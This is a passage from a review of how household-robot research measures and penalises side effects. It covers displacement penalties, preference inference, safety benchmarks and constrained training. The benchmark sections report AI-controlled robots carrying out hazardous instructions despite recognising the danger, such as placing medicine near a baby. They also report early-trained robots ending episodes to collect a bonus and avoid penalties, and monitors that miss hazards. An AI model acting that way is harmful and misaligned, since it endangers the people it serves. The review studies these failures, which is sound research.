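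Each measure can omit changes that the other records. If a robot shoves a cup from the middle of a table to its edge, the kinematic measure records 40 centimetres, but the logical measure may record nothing because the cup is still on the table. If the robot leaves the stove on, the logical measure records one unit and the kinematic measure records nothing. The counting rule also does not distinguish between a lamp on the living-room floor and a lamp in the garden, since each counts as one unit.

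A researcher can compute both measures either by adding up every change over the episode or by comparing two moments, such as the start and the end. If the robot drags a chair one metre to a shelf and later drags it back, the accumulated kinematic disarrangement is two metres and the start-to-end figure is zero. The start-to-end version uses the starting state as its baseline, as some of the grid-world penalties do.

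Neither definition makes an exception for objects that the task requires the robot to move. In the chore with three soda cans, the metres the cans have to travel from the living room to the kitchen count the same as the metres a lamp travels when the robot knocks it over. Srivastava and colleagues deal with this by recording 500 human demonstrations in virtual reality and expressing each secondary metric relative to human performance on the same activity. This shows whether a robot moves things much more than a person would, but it can hide a small accident. Suppose a person carries the three cans six metres each, or 18 metres in total. A robot that does the same and also knocks the lamp one metre across the floor scores 19 metres, only about 6 percent more.

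Srivastava and colleagues intended these metrics for evaluating robots. The documentation recommends against computing them during training because some of them slow the simulator considerably.

### How disarrangement left the scoring

The later paper *BEHAVIOR-1K* still reported the kinematic measure. In its CollectTrash task, a robot gathers empty bottles and cups and throws them into a bin. The paper compares a robot that acted only on its current view with one that also received its last three observations. The robot with memory succeeded more often (63 percent of attempts versus 42 percent) and displaced objects less (10.8 metres on average versus 12.3). It presumably wasted fewer moves, although both averages varied by several metres. A third robot, which never completed the task, recorded a displacement of 0.00 metres.

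These figures contain little information about accidents. To save computing time, the two successful robots used ready-made actions such as "pick" and "navigate". The simulator checked only that the final pose was possible, then put the robot straight into it. An arm that jumps to its destination cannot knock a vase off a table on the way, so most of the 12 metres is probably the distance that rubbish was moved to the bin.

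Stanford then turned the benchmark into a yearly competition, with 50 tasks in 2025 and 100 in 2026, and dropped disarrangement from the scoring. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* for 2025 rank entries by average Q-score and list three secondary metrics: simulated time, distance navigated and displacement of the hands. The 2026 rules list the same three, and both years use them only to break ties. The hand metric now counts all movement, whereas the 2021 version counted only movement in contact with an object. None of the remaining measures depends on what happened to objects outside the goal.

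Neither set of rules explains the omission, which gives teams no reason to publish the information. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports a Q-score of 0.446 and a success rate of 27.3 percent for the ninth-placed entry of 2026. Neither figure measures side effects such as lamps ending up on the floor. The 2026 rules do require teams to submit videos, and they allow teams to use any information in the simulator during training. A team could therefore train its robot with a displacement penalty, but its ranking would improve only if the penalty raised the Q-score.

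### A price per metre in simulated kitchens

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and their collaborators went further and made displacement part of the reward. Their work began with *ManipulaTHOR* (Ehsani, Han and colleagues, 2021), which gave the robots in AI2-THOR a jointed arm and set them a task called ArmPointNav. The robot receives the coordinates of an object in a kitchen and of a destination, and must drive to the object, pick it up, carry it to the destination and release it. Grasping is easy because the hand is a sphere that can pick up whatever it touches, but it is harder to drive through a furnished kitchen with the arm outstretched.

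Ehsani and colleagues reported two success rates. The ordinary one depends only on the object the robot has to deliver. The other, "success rate without disturbance", counts only successes in which the robot neither hits nor moves anything else. They recognise that the robot sometimes has to move something else first, for example when a bowl hides the tomato it has to fetch, but the stricter metric still counts this as a disturbance.

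Ni, Ehsani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation*, first improved the robot's neural network and trained it longer. In kitchens the robot had never seen, with kinds of objects it had never handled, its success rate in delivering the object rose from 61.7 to 82.7 percent of episodes. The rate of success without disturbance rose only from 29.8 to 35.5 percent, so more than half of the new robot's successes left something out of place. In one example, a robot carries a pot from the stove to the dining table, as instructed, but on the way it pushes a toaster and a coffee maker off the counter and then shoves the coffee maker across the floor.

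Ni and colleagues then added a penalty to the reward:

$$r'_t = r_t + \lambda\,(d_{t-1}-d_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the ordinary task reward at step $t$. The simulator calculates $d_t$ by adding up the straight-line distance of every object from where it started, except the one the robot has to deliver. If the robot pushes a chair half a metre, $d$ rises by 0.5. With the $\lambda$ of 15 that Ni and colleagues chose, the robot loses 7.5 points. If it pushes the chair back, $d$ falls by 0.5 and the robot regains the points.

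Over a whole episode of $T$ steps, the penalty terms add up to

$$\lambda\big[(d_0-d_1)+(d_1-d_2)+\dots+(d_{T-1}-d_T)\big]=\lambda\,(d_0-d_T)=-\lambda\,d_T$$

The sum telescopes because each intermediate distance is added once and subtracted once. The first distance, $d_0$, is zero because nothing has moved yet, so only the final displacement is left. The robot can therefore move anything during the episode without adding to the total, as long as it puts everything back.

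This is exactly true only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Ni and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99. If the robot returns the chair 20 steps after moving it, the points it regains are worth about 6.1 at the time of the first push, so moving the chair temporarily lowers the robot's discounted total by about 1.4 points. Discounting gives the robot a mild reason to leave the chair alone, or at least to put it back soon.

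For the final score, Ni and colleagues count an episode as free of disturbance if the robot succeeds and $d_T$ is below about one centimetre. This limit applies to the total for the whole kitchen, so a robot that nudges four chairs by three millimetres each exceeds it.

### Learning the task before the penalty

When Ni and colleagues applied the penalty from the beginning of training, success fell to 18.0 percent and success without disturbance fell to 10.5 percent, both far below what the robot had achieved with no penalty. They also tried three versions that gave the robot an additional prediction exercise. Of the 20 runs across all four versions, 16 ended with a success rate below 10 percent. In these failed runs, the robots picked up the object in 94 percent of episodes and then ended the episode within about seven steps, although they had 200 available. Picking up the object earns a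 bonus, and a robot that stops there risks no penalty on the way to the destination.

Ni and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages exploration. A robot early in training bumps into furniture whatever it tries, so it learns to stop before it can deliver anything. Their remedy is to train the robot for 20 million steps on the task reward alone, then for 25 million with the penalty added. The table shows averages over five runs for robots trained for 45 million steps in total, without the prediction exercises.

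| Training | Success | Success without disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 82.7% | 35.5% |
| Penalty from the start | 18.0% | 10.5% |
| Constraint, multiplier starting at 1 | 30.8% | 15.2% |
| Constraint, multiplier starting at 15 | 0% | 0% |
| Task reward first, then penalty | 80.1% | 46.5% |

The same $\lambda$ of 15 gave 18 percent success in one row and 80 percent in another, so the failure did not come from too large a penalty weight. A good policy existed under the penalized reward, but robots trained on that reward from scratch did not find it. The grid worlds were too small to show much of this problem, because an agent on a small board will usually find the route around the box.

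The two stages also reverse the schedule that Turner and colleagues suggest for AUP, which starts with a high $\lambda$ and lowers it. Ni and colleagues are concerned with how an agent learns, not with when it is safe to deploy, and they can start with no penalty because breaking objects in a simulator does no real damage. A robot learning in someone's kitchen could not safely start without a penalty.

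The rows labelled "constraint" give results for PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method from research on safe reinforcement learning. The designer sets a limit on total disturbance, here zero, instead of fixing $\lambda$, and the program raises $\lambda$ for as long as the robot exceeds the limit. A limit of zero is harsh because total displacement cannot be negative, so $\lambda$ never falls and keeps rising until the robot disturbs nothing. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the method, because these robots trained in a single stage. The results show that adjusting $\lambda$ automatically does not replace learning the task first, but they leave open how a constraint would perform in the second stage.

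Later work with constraints starts closer to that second stage. It uses vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements and have usually already had a good deal of training. *ShieldVLA* (2026) compares its method with SafeVLA, which fine-tunes such a model with PPO-Lagrangian. The paper counts an attempt as successful only if the robot reaches the goal with no safety violation. ShieldVLA had the lowest collision rates and the highest success rates in nearly all of its test environments.

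The penalty reduced the size of the accidents as well as their number. After both stages of training, one version of the robot succeeded in 81 percent of episodes, and in about 80 percent it succeeded while keeping total displacement below one metre. In about 5 percent of episodes, robots from the two-stage training moved an object and then put it back roughly where it had been. Nobody had programmed this behaviour, but the formula rewards it. The robots also began almost every episode by looking down, which gave them a better view of what they might hit. Ni and colleagues had added camera and arm rotations to the available actions after noticing that robots often disturbed objects they could not see or steer around.

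Ni and colleagues designed an exercise in which the robot predicts whether its next action will disturb anything. Adding it to the two-stage training raised success without disturbance only from 46.5 to 47.1 percent, so most of the improvement comes from the order of training.

### What the kitchen penalty leaves out

In impact-penalty terms, Ni and colleagues combine the starting-state baseline with a plain distance. That baseline gives the robot a reason to interfere, as it did in the sushi world. If somebody pulls out a chair to sit down, $d$ rises, and the robot can earn points by pushing the chair back under the table. The problem did not appear in the experiments because the kitchens contain no people. Nothing there moves unless the robot moves it, so the starting state and the state after inaction are the same, and the results are not evidence for one baseline over the other.

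The formula handles offsetting as Lindner and colleagues would want, at least for this task. Ni and colleagues leave the delivered object out of $d$, so the robot gains points for returning a chair but none for carrying the pot back to the stove. This works because ArmPointNav specifies exactly one object that should move, whereas a chore like cooking dinner changes dozens of objects.

Leaving out that object also means that nothing in the penalty protects an egg, one of the objects in the test kitchens, while the robot is carrying it. For all other objects, the formula counts only changes in position. A robot that turns on a burner or soaks a book without moving it incurs no penalty. A vase that breaks on the floor adds the same penalty as an unbreakable cup that lands in the same place. The penalty for pushing a chair one metre is twice the penalty for knocking a laptop half a metre off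 a desk. BEHAVIOR's logical disarrangement would count the burner and the wet book, but no measure of pure displacement can treat the laptop's fall as worse than the chair's move.

Ni and colleagues chose to measure disturbance rather than collisions. Detecting collisions requires the simulator to compute contact forces, whereas detecting disturbance only requires comparing positions. The robots also learn from images, so they would have trouble learning to avoid collisions that leave no visible trace, such as bumping into a wall. Ignoring these collisions is a significant gap for a real robot, since hitting a wall can damage the robot or the wall.

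### Displacement in the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Several newer benchmarks score what happens to objects outside the task, but they disagree about what counts as harm. *VLSA* (2025) sets tabletop tasks with everyday objects near the target or in the robot's path, and reports the share of episodes with no collisions. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, consider such a rule too strict. A robot that takes something off a bed may press on the mattress without harming it, and in a crowded cupboard it may have to push one jar aside to reach another. They want to score the consequences of contact instead.

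Their proposal is especially relevant because they apply it to BEHAVIOR. They criticise its Q-score for ignoring non-target objects and how the robot achieved its goals, and they define two replacements. The first, sQ, withdraws credit for a goal predicate if the robot dropped or mishandled the object, or left something like a kettle or a mug tilted more than 30 degrees from its original orientation. The second, seQ, also adds a point for each supporting object, such as a chopping board, that is unharmed. In one example, the robot satisfies four of six goal predicates, for a Q-score of 0.67. The two supporting objects are a box and a chopping board, and the robot drops the board. Its seQ is therefore (4 + 1)/8, or about 0.63. If the board had been unharmed, it would have been 0.75.

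However, seQ covers only objects that the task definition lists. Rasouli and colleagues chose this limit to keep the computation simple and to make sure the robot has been told about every object that affects its score. The definition of the soda-can chore doesn't list the living-room lamp, so a robot that breaks the lamp loses nothing under seQ either. Ni and colleagues' sum would include the lamp automatically.

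Another disagreement is about when to check. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends BDDL with safety constraints, such as keeping clear of an obstacle, that the simulator checks at every step. A robot that knocks a cup over and then stands it up again would pass a test based on final positions but fail one that forbids touching the cup. Checking every step also makes sense for things that move by themselves. Some of the obstacles in *LIBERO-Safety* are human hands holding objects, and how far a hand has moved doesn't measure what the robot did.

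*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest counterpart to the kitchen experiments, a benchmark of 80 tasks in two simulated kitchens, an office and a study. The benchmark records a collision if any non-target object moves by more than one centimetre or turns by more than 0.1 radians, about six degrees. It also records one if the robot presses on fixed furniture with a sustained force of more than 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of milk. This closes two of the gaps in Ni and colleagues' measure, because it counts a vase that tips over and a cupboard door that the robot forces.

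| Work | What counts | Which objects | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR, kinematic | metres moved | all | accumulated, or start to end |
| BEHAVIOR, logical | changed facts, one unit per item for position | all | accumulated, or start to end |
| Ni and colleagues | metres moved | all except the target | start to end |
| Rasouli and colleagues | dropping, mishandling, tilting | those in the task definition | during the task and at the end |
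| Cui and colleagues | breaking a stated constraint | those the constraint covers | every step |
| Li and colleagues | moving over 1 cm, turning over 0.1 radians, force on furniture | all except the target, plus furniture | yes or no per episode |

Li and colleagues object to earlier benchmarks that treat a two-millimetre nudge like a sweep that knocks a cup off the table. Their thresholds exclude such nudges, but each episode still gets only a yes or a no, so a robot that shifts one cup by two centimetres scores the same as one that clears the whole shelf. The unreachability penalty has the same weakness. The total distance that objects move, in metres, does increase with the damage, at least roughly.

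Li and colleagues tested three VLAs, each in uncluttered scenes and in scenes with 6 to 15 extra objects in the robot's way. The best, π0.5, completed 70 percent of the uncluttered tasks, and 66 percent without a collision. With clutter, it completed 61 percent, and 48 percent without a collision. About four fifths of its successes in clutter were therefore clean, compared with just under three fifths for Ni and colleagues' best-known result, the 46.5 percent in the table above. The two figures are not directly comparable because the tests differ in how much movement they allow and how far the robot travels. Ni and colleagues' robot drives through an entire kitchen and may move all objects by a total of one centimetre, while Li and colleagues' robot stays in one furnished workspace and is allowed one centimetre per object.

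Li and colleagues use displacement to score the robots but do not penalize it in training. Their robots imitate demonstrations from a motion planner that steers around obstacles. On twelve of the tasks, a π0.5 model trained only on uncluttered demonstrations completed 24 percent of cluttered episodes, and 16 percent without a collision. One trained only on cluttered demonstrations completed 55 percent, and 38 percent without a collision. The share of successes that were collision-free rose only from 66 to 69 percent, so training on cluttered demonstrations mainly helped the robot finish its task in clutter. In Ni and colleagues' kitchens, adding the penalty raised that share from 43 to 58 percent, while overall success fell slightly.

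## The case for learning which changes people mind

Suppose a robot moves a bottle of medicine from a high shelf to a low table, then moves a toy from the stairs to a shelf. Nobody asked for either change. If both objects travel two metres, a displacement penalty penalizes both changes equally. Relative reachability and AUP hardly penalize either one, because the robot can put both objects back. The parent of a small child would object to the medicine being on the table and be glad the toy was off the stairs.

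Researchers who hold the third view conclude that the robot needs information about people, since the size and reversibility of a change don't determine whether anyone minds it. A penalty can also discourage changes that people want but forget to request. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that has to put an apple on a plate but opens the cabinet and finds that the plate is stained. The robot should wipe the plate first, but wiping changes the plate's logical state, so BEHAVIOR's logical disarrangement measure would count it against the robot, just as it would count staining a clean plate.

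Preferences also differ between households and cultures, so designers often learn about a side effect only after they have sold the product. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives two examples involving robot vacuum cleaners. One in Florida ran over animal feces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Another, in South Korea, sucked in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem that came to light only once people in Asia were using the product. Hardly any objects moved in either case, so a sum of displacements would have stayed near zero.

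### Inferring preferences from a lived-in room

Supporters of impact penalties see the way people have arranged their rooms as a reason to leave things alone. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, instead use it as evidence about what people care about. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the middle of the room. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. Somebody who didn't care about vases would probably have broken it by now, so the robot can infer that she does.

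The method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, turns this into a calculation. The designer describes each state $s$ by a list of features $f(s)$, such as the number of broken vases and whether Alice is standing on a carpet. Alice's reward is a weighted sum of these features, $\theta^\top f(s)$, and the robot has to find the weights $\theta$.

The robot also needs an assumption about how Alice behaves. Shah and colleagues assume that the probability that she takes an action is proportional to $e^{Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's value to her under $\theta$, so she chooses almost at random between options of nearly equal value and almost always picks the better one when the difference is large.

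For any candidate $\theta$, the robot can then work out how likely Alice was to leave the room as the robot found it. It considers every sequence of states and actions $\tau$ that could have led from an earlier state to the present state $s_0$, and adds up their probabilities:

$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\tau\ \text{ending in}\ s_0}p(\tau\mid\theta)$$

It adjusts the weights $\theta$ step by step to make this probability as high as possible, while a prior keeps them from growing without limit. It then adds the inferred weights to the weights for the designer's specified task: $\theta_{\text{final}}=\theta_{\text{Alice}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$. The factor $\lambda$ multiplies the task reward, whereas in an impact penalty it multiplies the penalty.

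An example with invented numbers shows how strong the evidence can be. Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, each time choosing between two equally short routes, one of which goes through the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she takes that route half the time, and the chance that the vase survives all ten crossings is about 0.001. If she would lose 3 points by breaking it, she takes the safe route about 95 percent of the time, and the chance is about 0.6. An intact vase is therefore about 600 times as likely if she minds breaking it. Walking on a carpet leaves no trace, so the state of the carpet is weak evidence of whether she likes walking on it.

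### Where the inference succeeds and fails

Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds against three other agents. One followed only the specified task reward. Another also received a penalty for any change from the starting features. The third used undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline. The table gives the results when the robot knew where Alice had started.

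| Room | Task reward only | Penalty on change from start | Relative reachability | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Vase and moving toy train | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Apples to pick, no stated task | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Batteries, task reward includes the train | passes | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | passes |
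| Batteries, task reward omits the train | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Vase far from Alice's route | fails | passes | passes | fails |

In the toy-train room, the agent penalized for change immediately steps on the train, because a broken train's position stops changing. This is interference, as with the sushi on the conveyor belt. The inference method gives no weight to the train's position, because that position doesn't help explain why the room looks as it does.

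The battery room is the best evidence for the third view. The train stops after ten steps unless someone gives it a new battery, and nobody replaces used ones. There were two batteries earlier, and now there is one and the train is still running. From this, the robot infers that Alice wants the train to run, so it delivers the remaining battery even when its task reward depends only on the door. Using up the battery is irreversible, and both penalties treat it as a side effect, even though Alice wants it.

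The inference can also go wrong in the same room. A wish to keep the train running and a dislike of batteries would explain the missing battery almost equally well, so the robot concludes that both are true. The mistake is harmless here, but in a real home it might lead the robot to throw away the spare batteries.

In the last room in the table, the vase is nowhere near the route Alice would have taken, so the robot can't infer her wishes from the fact that it is intact. The robot gives the vase almost no weight and breaks it. Relative reachability protects the vase without needing any information about Alice. The inference method also succeeds if the robot doesn't know where Alice started, because it then considers pasts in which she began at the purple door and would have walked into the vase. This works only if some plausible past puts the vase at risk.

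The robot must also guess how long Alice has been active. It learns little if it assumes too short a time. If it assumes too long a time, it still tends to learn what to leave alone, but it underestimates what she wants done, because someone who has picked two apples in a hundred steps appears not to want apples much.

The method's assumptions are harder to meet in real homes. The robot needs a model of how the world responds to every action, the program has to list every state, and the designer has to choose the features by hand. If nobody includes a feature for broken vases, the robot cannot give broken vases any weight. The method therefore still depends on someone foreseeing what might matter, whereas relative reachability needs no list of features.

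Shah and colleagues also point out that a robot will usually infer that the occupant prefers the room as it is, even though the task is to change it. In BEHAVIOR's soda-can chore, the robot might infer that the occupant likes having the cans on the living-room floor. Shah and colleagues suggest separating what the occupant was trying to do from what they were careful not to disturb, or having the robot ask the occupant when the inferred and stated goals conflict.

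Testing the method in a household simulator would raise another problem, because nobody has lived in the simulated house and a task author put the cans on the floor. A researcher would first have to simulate an occupant whose habits had shaped the rooms.

### Asking people, or having them move the vase

A more direct way to learn what people mind is to let them watch the robot and object to what it does. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method in which the robot starts with no knowledge of side effects and learns a penalty for them from human feedback. The task takes priority, so the robot may give up only a fixed amount of task performance, called the slack, to avoid side effects. If the fastest route takes 20 steps and the slack is 2, the robot may take up to 22 steps to avoid a rug. Because of this priority, Saisubramanian and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for side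 effects that threaten safety.

Feedback also takes people a lot of time to give, and it may be biased or come too late. The robot may also be unable to use it. A robot whose model of the room leaves out rugs cannot learn to avoid them, however often someone complains. If rugs cover the whole floor, the robot cannot avoid them whatever it learns.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, therefore have people change the room instead of the robot. The robot plans its task and shows the user a few sample runs. The user estimates the damage and chooses from a set of possible modifications, such as covering the rug, moving the vase into a corner or blocking off part of the room. The best modification is the one with the highest value of

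$$U=(N_{\text{before}}-N_{\text{after}})-C$$

where $N$ is the penalty for side effects and $C$ is the cost of the modification. The robot then plans again in the modified room. If it can no longer do its task within the slack, or if the damage has not decreased, the user undoes the modification and tries another.

The test used a simulated room of 15 by 15 squares, in which a robot pushed a box to a goal. Dirtying the rug or knocking over a vase lowered the score by 5 points, and moving the vase lowered it by 1, so moving a vase that the robot would otherwise hit gained 4 points. After seeing at most five sample runs, a simulated user could choose from 24 modifications to the room and find one that prevented the side effects without changing the robot's behaviour. Trying only three varied modifications worked about as well as considering all 24.

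For comparison, other robots learned from human approval and disapproval, with at most 500 pieces of feedback. A robot that only stopped taking the disapproved actions did about as badly as one that received no feedback, because it often switched to other actions that were just as harmful. A robot that used the feedback to predict which other actions people would dislike did better.

The user in the experiment has exact figures for the damage, but real householders would have to estimate it. People do seem willing to help. In a survey with 180 valid responses about a household robot, 74 percent said they would put down a protective sheet, and 64 percent of those would pay $10 for it. About 77 percent said they would tolerate mild side effects, such as a robot spraying water on a wall while cleaning the floor. These answers concern minor nuisances, so they are weak evidence of how people would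 react if a robot broke an heirloom.

### Telling a robot what counts as safe

Several household benchmarks instead list what people mind. Lu and colleagues built IS-Bench from BEHAVIOR-1K tasks in OmniGibson, the simulator BEHAVIOR-1K uses. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, propose safety principles from scenes and task lists, then removed those that were very rare or hard to simulate. The remaining 30 principles include turning off burners after use, closing cabinets and keeping chemicals away from food. The benchmark has 161 scenarios with 388 safety risks.

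Each risk has a safety goal, written as a logical condition like BEHAVIOR's goal predicates, and a trigger that determines when the simulator checks that goal. For example, the plate must be clean before the robot puts the apple on it, and the stove must be off at some point after the robot turns it on.

The agents are vision-language models, which take images and text and choose the robot's next action. Lu and colleagues tested them by telling them to consider hazards in general, by telling them to list the risks before planning, and by giving them the safety goals themselves. "Safe success" in the table means the robot completed the task and met every safety goal that took effect. The last column gives the share of required precautions that the robot took before a risky step.

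| Model and instruction | Success | Safe success | Precautions taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general reminder | 81.3% | 33.8% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o, list the risks first | 53.8% | 33.8% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o, safety goals stated | 76.3% | 67.5% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, general reminder | 78.8% | 42.5% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, list the risks first | 75.0% | 52.5% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, safety goals stated | 66.3% | 58.8% | 100% |

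GPT-4o dropped from 81.3 to 33.8 percent even though it had already been told to consider hazards. Listing the risks made it take more precautions but complete fewer tasks, so its rate of safe success stayed the same. Giving it the actual safety goals doubled that rate. GPT-4o could mostly carry out the precautions, but it often didn't know which ones people wanted.

This supports the third view's claim that robots lack information about preferences. It doesn't show that anyone can supply that information in advance, because the stated goals are the kind of list that Amodei and colleagues doubted a designer could complete. IS-Bench also covers only part of the side-effect problem. Its agents choose from 18 ready-made skills such as "open" and "wipe", so the results are about planning and provide little evidence about accidents such as a clumsy arm knocking over a lamp.

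### Current models know more than they use

Newer models are much better at recognizing hazards, but they don't reliably act on what they recognize. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) put twelve vision-language models in control of a simulated robot arm in 91 hazardous scenes. In one, the robot has to close a microwave while a cat is in the door's path. None of the hazardous tasks can be completed safely, so the right response is to refuse. Chang and colleagues also showed the models the same scenes and instructions and asked whether following the instructions would be risky.

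| Model | Judged risky when asked | Refused because of the danger | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |

In the remaining episodes, the robot failed for some other reason. The simulator has no fire or breakage, so "harm" means that the robot created a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a lit burner.

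In about half of the harmful episodes across all twelve models, the model did not mention the victim or the hazard in its written thoughts. Reminding the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced the harm rate from 37.4 to 30.4 percent. Part of the problem is therefore that the models don't use the relevant knowledge while controlling the robot.

The models did worst on poisoning, where the robot might have to put a closed bottle of medicine within reach of a baby. They caused harm in 61 percent of these episodes and refused in only 7 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 placed medicine next to a baby while taking care not to touch the baby. An impact penalty would do no better here, because the task itself requires moving the bottle, and that move is easy to reverse and disturbs nothing else.

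VLAs cannot refuse in words, and they almost never refused by staying still. One VLA, π0.5, caused harm in 19 percent of hazardous episodes. Chang and colleagues then fine-tuned it on demonstrations that contained no hazards. It completed more of the safe control tasks, but its harm rate rose to 35 percent because it had also become better at carrying out the dangerous instructions.

A separate model could watch the robot and stop it in time. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests such monitors on 438 videos of household hazards, some recorded in BEHAVIOR, and treats damage to the home as a separate category from injury. A monitor gets full marks only if it warns at least 200 milliseconds before the point of no return. The tested models frequently missed the object that made the situation dangerous.

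Monitors can also be too strict. *EMBGuard* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized only 42.8 percent of safe situations as safe, compared with 61.5 percent for a small model trained on hazards. A household would soon switch off a monitor that stopped the robot during more than half of its harmless actions.

### Training a robot on named hazards

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, went beyond testing and trained robots to avoid hazards from a list. Their benchmark, Safety-CHORES, runs in AI2-THOR and draws on 150,000 computer-generated homes. The robot has to find an object, pick one up, or do both. There are five types of hazard:

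- corners, where the robot can get stuck and collide repeatedly
- blind spots, where it hits something it saw earlier but can no longer see
- fragile collections, where it damages delicate things near the object it is picking up
- critical points, where it topples something precariously placed, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove, which it must not touch

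An example on the *SafeVLA* project page shows why task success alone is misleading. A robot sent to fetch a bowl pushes a cooler, scatters billiard balls across the floor and repeatedly hits a drawer with its arm. It then picks up the bowl and completes the task.

Zhang and colleagues give each violation a cost of 1 and set a limit on the average total cost of each type:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_{i,t}\Big]\le b_i\ \text{ for every hazard type } i$$

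Here $r_t$ is the task reward at step $t$, $c_{i,t}$ is the cost for hazard type $i$, and $b_i$ is its limit. Training enforces these limits by adjusting penalty weights, as PPO-Lagrangian did in Ni and colleagues' kitchens, but the penalties apply to named hazards rather than to change in general.

Ni and colleagues trained from scratch with a cost limit of zero. Zhang and colleagues started from a trained model and set the limit at about 2.3, a fifth of the cost of FLaRe, which trains the same model on task reward alone. The table gives each method's success rate and average cost per episode. The fixed penalty uses the same hazard costs but keeps their weight constant.

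| Task | Task reward only (FLaRe) | Fixed penalty | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 86.5%, cost 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5%, cost 43.4 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, the constraint reduced the cost by 83.58 percent compared with FLaRe, and the robots succeeded slightly more often. The cost in the last task was still substantial, at about eight per episode. The constraint also kept the cost low in scenes with unfamiliar goals and instructions, where every method failed nearly every time. The constrained robot's average cost there was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe.

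Two methods from 2026 build on this work. *ShieldVLA* reduced the safety cost by a further 57 percent on average across five environments, two of them from Safety-CHORES. It trains the robot only on the task when the robot is in a state it can safely continue from, and only on recovery otherwise, rather than weighing reward against safety in every state. A vision-language model checks each camera image against a list of criteria, so nobody has to label every step by hand. *SafeDojo* has the robot practise inside a model that predicts video of the results of its actions, and estimates the collision risk from those predictions.

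### What nobody thought to include

Defenders of general measures reply that a list, or a model that has learned from one, will miss whatever its makers didn't think of. In Safety-CHORES, for example, the check for dangerous equipment compares the objects the robot has touched and changed with a list in the program called "dangerous_items". If a hazardous object is missing from the list, this check never penalizes the robot for disturbing it. A displacement penalty would at least register that the robot had moved it.

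Training on varied scenes does not clearly solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues trained a robot in simple one-room scenes without the five hazards, its average cost in the object-finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0, and its success rate fell from 86.5 to 64.5 percent. The simpler rooms may account for some of the difference, but the result suggests that robots learn caution largely from hazards they have encountered. Robots trained with the hazards performed fairly well when the colours, lighting and materials changed, but that test added no new types of hazard.

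The choice of simulator shortens the list further. Chang and colleagues collected 57 possible causes of household harm from safety standards and insurance surveys, and kept 17. They removed causes that a robot could not bring about by handling objects, such as theft, and those that their simulator could not represent, such as gas leaks and burning clothes. They dropped hygiene entirely because the simulator cannot show dirt on a surface, so the Florida vacuum cleaner's accident would have been excluded too. IS-Bench does not check nine of its 30 principles in the simulator, including storing sharp tools safely and drying a wet floor. For these, a language model judges only whether the agent mentions them beforehand.

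The simulator's limits affect general measures too. A program cannot count dirt that the simulator doesn't represent, and relative reachability cannot register a gas leak that the simulator doesn't simulate. A general measure covers only the objects and states that the simulator represents, but it covers all of them, including those that no safety researcher considered, as with the vase that Alice never walked past.

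*ShieldVLA* tries to extend the list automatically. It reports that a fixed set of criteria often misses rare failures, so it searches for cases where the criteria rate an unsafe image as safer than a safe one. A larger vision-language model then proposes a new criterion that would have distinguished the two. This can reveal hazards that nobody wrote down, but it relies on labels recording whether anything unsafe happened in each episode, so someone must already have recognized the damage.

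## Can a penalty on change tell a chore from its side effects?

Tidying a room means moving objects, and cooking permanently destroys ingredients, so the chore itself is often the largest change a household robot makes. Suppose a robot carries three soda cans six metres each to the kitchen bin and loses 15 points for every metre it moves a can, the penalty Ni and colleagues set in their kitchens. Unless the designer exempts the cans, the robot loses 270 points for doing what its owner asked.

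Many chores also transform objects. *Rearrangement* (2020), which proposes putting a room in order as a standard test for robots, lists chopping vegetables, washing a dish and whisking an egg as everyday examples. Srivastava and colleagues observe that most household activities involve such changes, and each BEHAVIOR activity requires two to eight kinds.

Supporters of impact penalties answer that the task reward outweighs the penalty for necessary changes. With the right λ, the robot should crack the eggs and still go round the vase. Whether such a λ exists depends on how the penalty for the eggs compares with the penalty for the vase.

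### Three eggs and a vase

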